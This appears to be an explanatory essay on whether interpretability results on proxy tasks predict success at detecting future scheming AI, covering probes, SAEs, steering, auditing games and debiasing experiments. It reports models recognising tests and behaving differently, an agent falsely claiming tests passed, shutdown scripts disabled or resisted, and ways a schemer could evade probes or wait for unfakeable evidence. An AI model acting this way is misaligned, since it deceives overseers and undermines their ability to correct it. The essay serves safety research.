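# Do interpretability results on today's test tasks predict its usefulness against future scheming AI?

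## What the test tasks are and what they stand in for

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network while it works. The field exists because developers mostly cannot explain the abilities of large language models, which come from a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists what researchers would like from the field, including ways to monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour from within, and predict what it will do in untested situations.

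Safety researchers often hope to use interpretability tools to catch an AI system that hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The systems that worry them most are far more capable than today's and do not exist yet, so researchers try the tools on tasks they can score now, such as removing a bias, detecting lies, or uncovering a goal that a colleague planted in a model. Such a task is a *proxy task*. The future problem it stands in for, here detecting scheming in far more capable systems, is the *target problem*. It is an open question how well success on a proxy task predicts success on the target problem, and the answer may well differ from one proxy task to the next.

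### The tools and the scores

A model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable text. The paper reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, its activations already encoded the rhyme word "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

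A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide for lay readers, gives an example with a model of three neurons. The average activation over many texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35], which serves as the cat direction. The simplest probe multiplies a new activation by this direction, number by number, and adds up the results. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67, so the model is probably processing something about cats, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores about 0.04, so it probably isn't. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and researchers want to detect properties such as lying.

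*Steering* uses a direction to change a model's behaviour. Researchers subtract the model's activations on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from its activations on one like "you're in a test". Removing the resulting direction while the model runs makes it act more as if nobody were testing it.

Both methods need someone to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not: it is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a small number of active features, which people then try to label. An early one, trained on a model with just 512 neurons, produced a feature that seemed to stand for God. (On closer inspection, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, such features often turned out vaguer than their labels, and the God feature might respond to any text with a whiff of awe.)

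Probes, steering and SAEs are *white-box* methods because they use the model's internals. *Black-box* methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down.

To test a detection method, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know about. They often build one and call it a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory mice. Anthropic, for example, trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

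Two scores recur in this work. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. At an AUROC of 0.95, a randomly chosen lie outscores a randomly chosen honest answer 95% of the time, while guessing gives 0.5. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative cases that the detector flags. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be hard to use when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie and the detector catches every lie at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million answers, it would flag all 100 lies and about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

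### Scheming, and why anyone wants to look inside

Scheming means that an AI system strategically deceives its overseers in order to pursue aims they did not intend, though published definitions vary slightly. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so a model that openly does the wrong thing is at most "scheming-related". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as using strategic deception to get around safety tests and controls, for example by feigning helpfulness during testing and turning hostile once deployed. Strategic deception here means a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes honest mistakes, hallucinations, and known falsehoods told with no intent to deceive.

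The case for white-box methods follows almost directly from the definition of scheming. An honest model and a capable schemer would both pass the overseers' tests, the first because it is honest and the second because failing would expose it. Adding more tests doesn't help if the schemer can recognise those as well. Any remaining difference between the two models lies in the computation that produced their answers, so people want to examine it directly.

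The strength of this argument depends on models being "capable", and today's models mostly aren't. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study that draws on 25 expert interviews, describes the written reasoning of current models as the most informative signal overseers have. In a personal note on the study, Taylor adds that models which deliberately misbehave usually get caught, either through that reasoning or because they admit it.

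Written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and points to a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend in the institute's pre-deployment tests. When Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, its activation-reading tool found signs in 16% of cases that the model took the situation for a test, although the model never wrote that down.

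*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes other limits of black-box monitoring. The monitor must be both trustworthy and capable enough to supervise the model it watches, and monitoring may fail if developers train a model against it. Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods a promising backstop. They say simple probes have begun to appear in some production systems, but more advanced techniques are still experimental and too immature for broad safety-critical use.

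### North Stars and proxy tasks

Researchers cannot test an interpretability tool on the target problem because the relevant models do not exist yet and will probably differ in kind from present ones. Even once they exist, a model that schemed well would look honest, so researchers would not know to label it a schemer and check the detector's result against that label.

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, following disappointing work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for the first half of that year it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what practical benefit a smaller error brought, or how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned far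 more once it tested SAEs on specific tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a probe built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong.

The team now recommends that researchers work backwards from a theory of how their work could help advanced AI go well. They would pick a "North Star" on that path, meaning a real problem whose solution would matter, and then find a proxy task that they can score on today's models and that tracks progress towards the North Star. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had made progress on the North Star. Sam Marks of Anthropic had proposed a similar approach, which he called downstream applications. Google DeepMind uses the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task is not the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, to give researchers a baseline for judging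 more elaborate tools.

The Google DeepMind team's showcase example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but researchers saw that it had also become much better at recognising tests and was behaving accordingly. When they subtracted a direction for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this effect in a model that shows it now. The team raises two concerns in footnotes. The direction might itself contain some misalignment and so create the behaviour it appeared to reveal, which the team doubts but thinks worth checking. Sonnet may also have been recognising fiction in general rather than tests.

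Google DeepMind acknowledges that using proxy tasks gives researchers a new way to fool themselves, because people who optimize hard for a proxy end up fitting its quirks. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would score very well on the benchmark but miss real strategic deception. For some problems, the team thinks no decent proxy exists yet. Future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and detecting deception in that reasoning matters a great deal, but today's prototypes are such an uncertain guide that the team suggests waiting.

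### Two proxies for catching a schemer

Google DeepMind works through a hypothetical project to catch an AI that schemes against its developers, and splits the project into two North Stars.

The first intended use of interpretability is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The proxy task is an auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a goal into a model and a second group, human or AI, tries to discover it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have already run one. A major advantage of this setup is that the first group knows the goal and can check the second group's answer.

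Google DeepMind then qualifies this in a footnote. The investigators in that experiment had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had instilled the goal. Some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, and Google DeepMind finds it "highly unclear" that this would work in a real case. Anthropic's later account supports the footnote, since it reports that the interpretability tools had won earlier rounds by helping investigators trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Anthropic has since run the game without giving investigators that data.

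In one footnote, the post describes model organisms in general as far from perfect but good enough for useful projects. Another footnote supports building models to show one specific property, but expresses less enthusiasm for trying to build an all-purpose replica of a misaligned future system. The main text leaves constructed model organisms off its list of reliably useful settings because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise".

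The second North Star is to detect deception in future systems, and its proxy is to detect lies that models tell unprompted today. Google DeepMind's example is a model that has faked its tests. For instance, a coding agent might report that a test suite passed when it never ran one. Someone then asks the agent about the tests, and a probe scores the activations behind its answer. Because nobody planted the behavior, the case is more lifelike than a model organism, but it is harder to be sure that the agent is lying. It may instead have lost track of what it did, or be producing the sort of sentence that usually follows a coding task. Researchers first have to find such cases and then establish what the post calls "decent cause to believe that they are deception-ish".

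Here the doubt appears in the main text and goes further than in the footnotes. Google DeepMind grants that it could be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until better natural examples turn up. It refers readers to the paper by Smith and colleagues, three members of Google DeepMind who argue that nobody yet has the confidently labelled examples a deception detector needs. In its companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind still asks for better monitors for deception and scheming, with probes as a first layer because they take so little compute to run.

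### Where a proxy and its target can come apart

The two proxies fall short of the target in different places. Five features matter most.

| Feature | Planted goal | Lies about faked tests | Scheming in a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators know in advance | That a goal exists, but not which | Exactly which behaviour to look for | Possibly nothing |
| True labels | Yes, the trainers chose the goal | Partly: logs show what the model did, not what it believed | None that anyone can count on |
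| Capability | Today's models | Today's models | Far beyond today's |
| Concealment | As much as the trainers built in | Perhaps a false answer, with no sustained plan | Sustained and strategic |
| Origin of the flaw | Planted | Arose by itself | Arose by itself |

Which tool works best can depend on what investigators already know. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the Google DeepMind post, that SAEs did well when his team had no idea what was happening inside a model and wanted hypotheses, but did worse than probes and steering when the team already knew which concept it was looking for.

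An investigator may know that the target is lying and still have no labels, meaning no set of answers known for certain to be lies.

Capability includes general intelligence, how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and how readily it recognizes a test. Taylor suspects that overseers are currently playing on "easy-mode".

A model needs some awareness of what it is concealing, but Taylor writes in the personal note on the UK AISI study that flaws a model has no introspective awareness of are usually much harder to catch. One example is an isolated backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A detector can also lose its target without any intent on the model's part. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe fires, the training may move the concept to a direction that the probe doesn't cover.

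In a common case between "planted" and "arose by itself", experimenters state a goal in the prompt and observe what the model does. Much of the early evidence of scheming came from setups like this. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) contrasts that evidence with what it calls preliminary evidence that models scheme when nobody has given them a misaligned goal.

Researchers can now find much more unplanted misbehaviour to study than they could in 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts users had posted on X and counted 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported on UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol invented fake identities and tried to talk real people into approving malicious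 code. However, those two models were trying to fool outsiders, not their overseers.

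## How a result on a stand-in task counts as evidence

Suppose a method for detecting deception passes a proxy task. How much more likely is it now to work against a scheming AI far more capable than today's? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of useful methods that pass ÷ share of useless methods that pass)

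A method is "useful" here if it would work on the target problem. If useless methods pass the proxy task as often as useful ones, the fraction equals 1 and a pass is no evidence that a method is useful, however good the score. A pass is evidence only to the extent that useless methods tend to fail the proxy task.

### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, 20 of 100 candidate methods would work on the target problem, so a method picked at random has a 20% chance of being useful. On an easy proxy task, 90% of the useful methods pass, but so do 80% of the useless ones. On a hard proxy task, 60% of the useful methods and 10% of the useless ones pass.

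| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Useful methods that pass | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Useless methods that pass | 64 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 1.125 | 6 |
| Chance that a method is useful after a pass | about 22% | 60% |
| Chance that a method is useful after a failure | about 11% | 10% |

The easy task produces 82 passes, and only 18 of them belong to useful methods, so a pass hardly changes the picture. On the hard task, 12 of the 20 methods that pass are useful. (In the formula, odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4.)

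Failures are evidence too. Passing the easy task raises the probability that a method is useful by two percentage points, while failing it lowers that probability by nine, so the task is a reasonable way to screen out bad methods but a poor way to find good ones. The hard task can do both, but 80 of the 100 methods fail it, including eight of the 20 useful ones. A lab that dropped every method after one failure on the hard task would lose 40% of the useful methods.

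Nobody knows the pass rates of useful and useless methods on any proxy task, because nobody can yet check which methods are useful. When people disagree about whether a result matters, they often disagree about these rates, especially about how easily a useless method could have produced the same result.

### Why ten passes can be worth little more than one

If a second hard task were independent of the first, passing it would multiply the odds by six again and raise the probability from 60% to 90%. Passing ten such independent tasks would leave almost no doubt.

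Proxy tasks are rarely independent, though. Suppose that none of the ten tasks involves a model that is trying to hide something, and that the eight useless methods that passed the first task work well on models with nothing to hide but fail on models that conceal something. Those eight will then pass the other nine tasks too. After ten passes there are still 12 useful methods and eight useless ones, so the probability that a method that passed is useful is still 60%.

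Testing on more tasks filters out methods that passed by luck. If four of those eight methods had passed by chance and the useful methods kept passing, the four would drop out over the next few tasks and the probability would rise to 75% (12 of 16). More tasks without concealment would not raise it further, but a single task with a model that really conceals could expose the remaining four methods.

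When a detector works on ten datasets, the number of datasets matters less than whether any of them has a feature of the future scheming case that the others lack. Experimenters can add some of these features, such as an unknown target or a model with a reason to conceal, but every present-day proxy task will still lack at least the capability of a system that nobody has built.

### Three different forecasts

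People who ask whether a result will "transfer" may be asking which method will rank best, whether methods that use a model's internals will beat the baseline, or how reliable detection will be in absolute terms. The same experiment can support one of these forecasts and provide almost no evidence about another.

The ranking of methods is probably the easiest result to forecast. Google DeepMind describes the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best ways it can think of to predict which methods will suppress that awareness in future models. The best method in that work was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of investment. A ranking like this can hold on a harder problem even if every score falls, provided that all the methods get worse by about the same amount. It may reverse if the methods depend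 on different things. For example, a monitor that reads written reasoning could outrank a probe today and fall behind once models stop writing their reasoning down.

Whether methods that use a model's internals will beat simpler baselines depends on how well those baselines continue to work. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it had maths problems left to solve. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. These simple methods worked, so the researchers did not try resource-intensive white-box ones.

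In follow-up work, however, the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Simple methods had explained one model's behavior, but the fix did not fully work on others. If written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that use a model's internals could also outperform a baseline that relies on that reasoning even if they don't improve, but this would not make them reliable.

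A developer would need to know a detector's absolute reliability before trusting it, and this is what proxy scores support least. Suppose a detector flags 95% of scheming episodes (its *recall*) and 1% of all other episodes (its false-positive rate). If 10 episodes in every million involve scheming, a tenth of the rate of lies in the earlier example, the detector flags 9.5 of them on average. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, as before, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

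The false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000, for half the flags to be real. Researchers would need to see about 300,000 innocent episodes without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that, so a benchmark with a few hundred examples cannot show this.

A developer could still use the detector as a first filter and send everything it flags to a slower, more expensive check. If that check had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 100 false alarms and nine real cases would remain, few enough for a human team to read. The developer might also need only one confirmed case to learn that the model schemes. If misses were random, the two checks would be very unlikely to miss all ten real cases.

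But both hopes rest on the assumption of independence, which failed for the ten similar tasks. If one check flags an innocent episode, the other may flag it too, and a model that has learned to fool a detector once can probably do so again.

Percentages can also mislead when researchers try to explain a model instead of monitoring it. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue between researchers, discusses a common score for explanations. The score measures how much of a model's performance survives when a proposed explanation replaces part of the model, compared with replacing that part by its average output. One participant objects that the small model GPT-2 already gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale, so an explanation could cover 90% of GPT-4's performance and still leave out everything that makes it more worrying than GPT-2. This participant wants "many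 nines of reliability". Another replies that the important differences between models may be concentrated in a few places, which a partial explanation could capture, but accepts that listing a model's features to rule out a deceptive feature would take something like 99.9%.

### Marks's case for solving what nothing else solves

Marks's "downstream applications" are similar to proxy tasks. He worries that insights about a model's internals may be illusory, or real but unimportant. His favourite example is the saliency map, a picture that supposedly shows which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. On a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the silhouette, eye and beak. But the maps look just as convincing for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They seem to have been mostly detecting edges.

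Newer tools have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because the method did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a tool has found something real. Running the tool on random networks gives researchers a rough estimate of how often it produces such explanations when there is nothing to find.

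Such controls catch only the illusions that somebody has thought of, so Marks proposes a more general test, in which researchers apply their insight to a task whose goal has nothing to do with interpretability and try to beat the best other methods in a fair comparison. Making a model more honest would qualify, but finding the circuit for a behaviour would not, because only interpretability could succeed at it. For the honesty task, the other methods would include telling the model to be honest, showing it examples of honesty and fine-tuning it on those examples. Marks argues that an illusory insight should fail when used, so one that solves a problem no other method can solve, even a toy problem, is less likely to be an illusion.

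Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a demonstrated use is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than a quirk of the analysis. They also show that interpretability methods can fail to meet this standard, citing AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat these methods at steering language models.

This is a good argument that an insight is real, but it doesn't show that the insight will be useful later. A method can beat every rival on a toy problem because it has found something true about that problem, and that truth may still be useless against a scheming AI. Google DeepMind says it pairs each task with a North Star because such tasks help produce true insights, but not necessarily important ones.

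### Where ordinary training is blocked

Marks also recommends that interpretability researchers choose problems where something structural blocks the ordinary way of fixing a model, which is to collect inputs, judge the model's outputs and train it until the outputs are good. The ordinary way works very well when overseers can provoke the bad behaviour and recognise it. Marks therefore doubts that interpretability will beat the best ordinary methods at, say, making a model flatter its users less.

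Sometimes the obstacle is missing data. Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays where all the positive cases come from one hospital and all the negative cases from another. It learns to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the dataset might mean moving sick patients between them. Data can also be missing for an AI that waits for a safe moment to misbehave, because it might wait for evidence that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extraordinarily hard to factor.

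In other cases overseers have the data but cannot judge it. A coding model might cheat in a way too subtle for reviewers to notice, yet internally represent that it cheated, and this representation may be readable from its activations. Getting the model to confess does not fully replace reading its activations, because if nobody can check the confession independently, the model may be describing a secret it does not have.

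Scheming by a very capable model would probably involve both obstacles, which gives us a reason, independent of any benchmark, to expect methods that use internals to outperform the baseline on the target problem. But it gives no reason to expect a large edge or a reliable detector, because white-box methods could fail almost completely even where black-box methods fail completely.

The obstacles also make testing difficult, so auditing games withhold a known answer from the investigators. Google DeepMind suggests mimicking superhuman AI with a similar handicap, where investigators may not read the current model's outputs and may show them only to a weaker model.

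A handicap of this kind gives a proxy task a feature that most lack, but it is a restriction set by the task, and people in practice don't have to follow it. Marks admits that anyone who could collect extra data would outperform SHIFT, his own method for removing a bias. He also advises developers with a real problem to try getting better data or oversight before turning to interpretability.

### Fitting the test

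The most obvious objection to proxy tasks is overfitting, which Google DeepMind itself warns about. It is a case of *Goodhart's law* (a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it). Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that a team tries 20 variants of its method on the hard task and reports the best one. If the method is useless, each variant has a 10% chance of passing, so there is an 88% chance that at least one passes if the tries are independent. If the method is useful, at least one almost certainly will. A pass now multiplies the odds that the method is useful by about 1.1 instead of 6, raising the probability from 20% to 22%, so the hard task provides about as little evidence as the easy one.

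The damage depends on what people optimise. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, Google DeepMind argues that it was fine to tune the steering to stop the model recognising tests, but that tuning it for more misbehaviour would have been a mistake. Somebody who searches long enough for a vector that makes a model misbehave will find one, whatever the model was inclined to do. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because researchers who choose among vectors after seeing their effects are still partly selecting for misbehaviour. Several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to explore further to understand why.

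A success is stronger evidence when nobody was searching for it. Researchers studying hallucination with SAEs came across features that were active when a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts about unfamiliar subjects, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many methods can produce a vector that changes how often a model says "I don't know", but Google DeepMind found this result interesting because the researchers weren't searching for features related to refusing to answer.

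The team also tells researchers to attack their own proxies regularly, try them on different data, and replace any proxy that stops tracking its North Star. It is less clear how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking, because they get no feedback on the target problem until a capable schemer exists. The best substitute for that feedback is probably a task that differs from the rest in some important feature and that researchers set aside and use only once, since each reuse makes it a little more like the tasks they have already tuned on.

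### Scores and understanding

Another objection is that pursuing scores displaces the understanding researchers need to make predictions. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger responding to Google DeepMind imagines scoring research both by what people learn about a model and by how far they move a chosen metric. The blogger expects the metric to take priority, because interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals but have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The research that survives is then whatever scored well enough, and it may not have improved anyone's understanding.

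The blogger's main example is the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's tool for turning activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the text, and the description may include things the activation does not contain. The blogger concludes that the tool could fail on both scoreboards in the long run.

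The blogger's criticism is too harsh for present-day tasks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that AI agents equipped with the tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The team also checked its findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods. The criticism is stronger when applied to forecasting, since it is hard to say when a tool will stop working if nobody knows why it works.

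Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. He compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by toggling settings until the problem goes away. In the example with ten similar tasks, somebody who knew that a detector relied on the model not hiding anything could predict that it would fail on a model that does, which they could not learn from further passes on similar tasks.

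That understanding is hard to get. Gao reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer work uses models specially trained to be interpretable, and Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics anyone has devised. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because models absorb too much detail from the world for a person to hold, and because even a complete answer to one narrow question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

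More recently, and encouragingly, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are far more understandable than most of the field believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates from a sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could still play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with others. For catching a schemer, a complete picture matters more than knowing what most neurons do, because the rest could still contain something dangerous.

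Google DeepMind points out that a proxy task can itself test understanding, in response to the concern that the two must conflict. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does. Tasks and understanding therefore don't have to conflict, but researchers might not choose tasks like this when a simpler metric is available.

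### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

Some critics object to working backwards from a goal at all. Richard Ngo, in a comment on the Google DeepMind post, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. He thinks this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that incremental safety work can substantially reduce the risk. Ngo later clarified that his complaint was that unprincipled work might do harm as easily as good, and that he did not think everyone was doomed without a deep theory of intelligence.

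Google DeepMind grants that he may be right about where the biggest insights come from, and says its own team is divided. It argues that too much research is already driven by curiosity, because researchers enjoy it, and asks people to check after about two weeks whether an exploration is making progress.

The team's own favourite success gives Ngo some support, because Lindsey's group at Anthropic began the Sonnet 4.5 work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, and the objective result came afterwards. Even so, the group has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that it was putting more weight on safety research likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems had already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems.

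This dispute is mostly about where good methods come from. Even a method developed purely out of curiosity has to pass some test before anyone should rely on it. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* sets the fairly modest condition that research should have either some empirical grounding, such as improving results on a task, or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

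Ngo's objection does affect how to interpret a failure on a proxy task, because the failure is evidence about the method in its present form. In the worked example, the chance that this version is useful falls to about 10% after a failure, but a successor built on a better theory would have its own prior. This can justify continued funding for basic science whose tools lose to simple baselines today, but it is no reason to expect the current tools to catch a schemer.

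## Removing a bias when the unwanted concept is known

Debiasing is one of the easier jobs for an interpretability tool because researchers already know which concept they want the model to ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by withholding all data on which a biased classifier and an unbiased one would disagree. Overseers would similarly lack data on which an honest model and a capable schemer would behave differently.

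### Editing a classifier by hand

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so it could show which of the two the classifier had learned.

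The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. It had mostly learned gender. On the test set, its answers matched people's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. Those figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses.

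Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT, which has four steps.

1. Find the features that the classifier relies on. The candidates come from SAEs trained on Pythia's activations. A feature's influence is the classifier's error with that feature set to zero, minus its error on a normal run, where the error is −log(probability given to the correct label). Computing this separately for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimate it from how fast the error changes at points between the feature's normal value and zero. This gave them 67 features.
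2. Read each feature. A person looks at the passages of general text that activate it most, and at the words that become more or less likely when it is off. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN". The researchers kept the nursing feature and rejected the other, along with 54 more that had nothing to do with the profession.
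3. Set the 55 rejected features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies with those features still off.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy (50% is ideal) | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
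| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing is the baseline that worked under the same restriction. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "patient" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. SHIFT clearly beat it, and SHIFT with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data.

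The researchers also tried to run SHIFT on individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than with features. Surprisingly, choosing features by human judgement gave a better score on the worst group than choosing them using the balanced data.

### Deleting the words instead

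In March 2025 a blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, described a much simpler method: delete the pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then train a probe on what is left. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. (This probe read an early layer of Pythia. At the layer Marks and colleagues had used, it reached only 86.5%, so the choice of layer helped.)

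The post also suggests why deleting words can compete with SHIFT. A language model's first step, the embedding, turns each word into numbers before the model uses any context. Ten of SHIFT's 55 rejected features came from this step. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from removing embedding features, which is roughly equivalent to deleting words. On another model, a probe that used only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the deletions, so the task hardly needs a language model.

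A method that could recognise only single words would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence about harder cases. Marks accepted this criticism. He still thinks the experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended, because removing the features might have left enough traces of gender for the retrained probe to learn it again, but did not. However, he now worries that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting such words fails.

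Marks also points out that SHIFT keeps one advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires already knowing about the gender problem. A person reading features might notice a problem that nobody had suspected. The experiment could not test this because the researchers had chosen the bias themselves.

### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a finished classifier. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduced a related method, CAFT, that controls what a whole model learns. The paper tested it mainly on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on something narrow makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, models trained to write code with security holes may start recommending self-harm to users in unrelated conversations. The aim was to train a model to write insecure code without changing its other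 behavior.

The team first trains the model in the ordinary way and compares its activations before and after. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions along which the activations changed most, and SAEs provide an alternative list. People then read the texts that score high on each direction and pick out the unwanted ones. Some of the directions they found responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Finally, the team trains the original model again while removing the chosen directions from its activations. For a direction v of length 1, the calculation is

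new activation = x − (x · v)v

If the activation x is [3, 4] and the direction v is [1, 0], removing the component of x along v leaves [0, 4]. The model can't use the removed component during training, and training can't adjust the model through it. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

CAFT cut misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still wrote insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples instead were far more misaligned for the same amount of insecure code. Directions that people had picked by reading worked better than random or top-ranked ones, so the interpretation helped. Principal component analysis did better than SAEs on both models.

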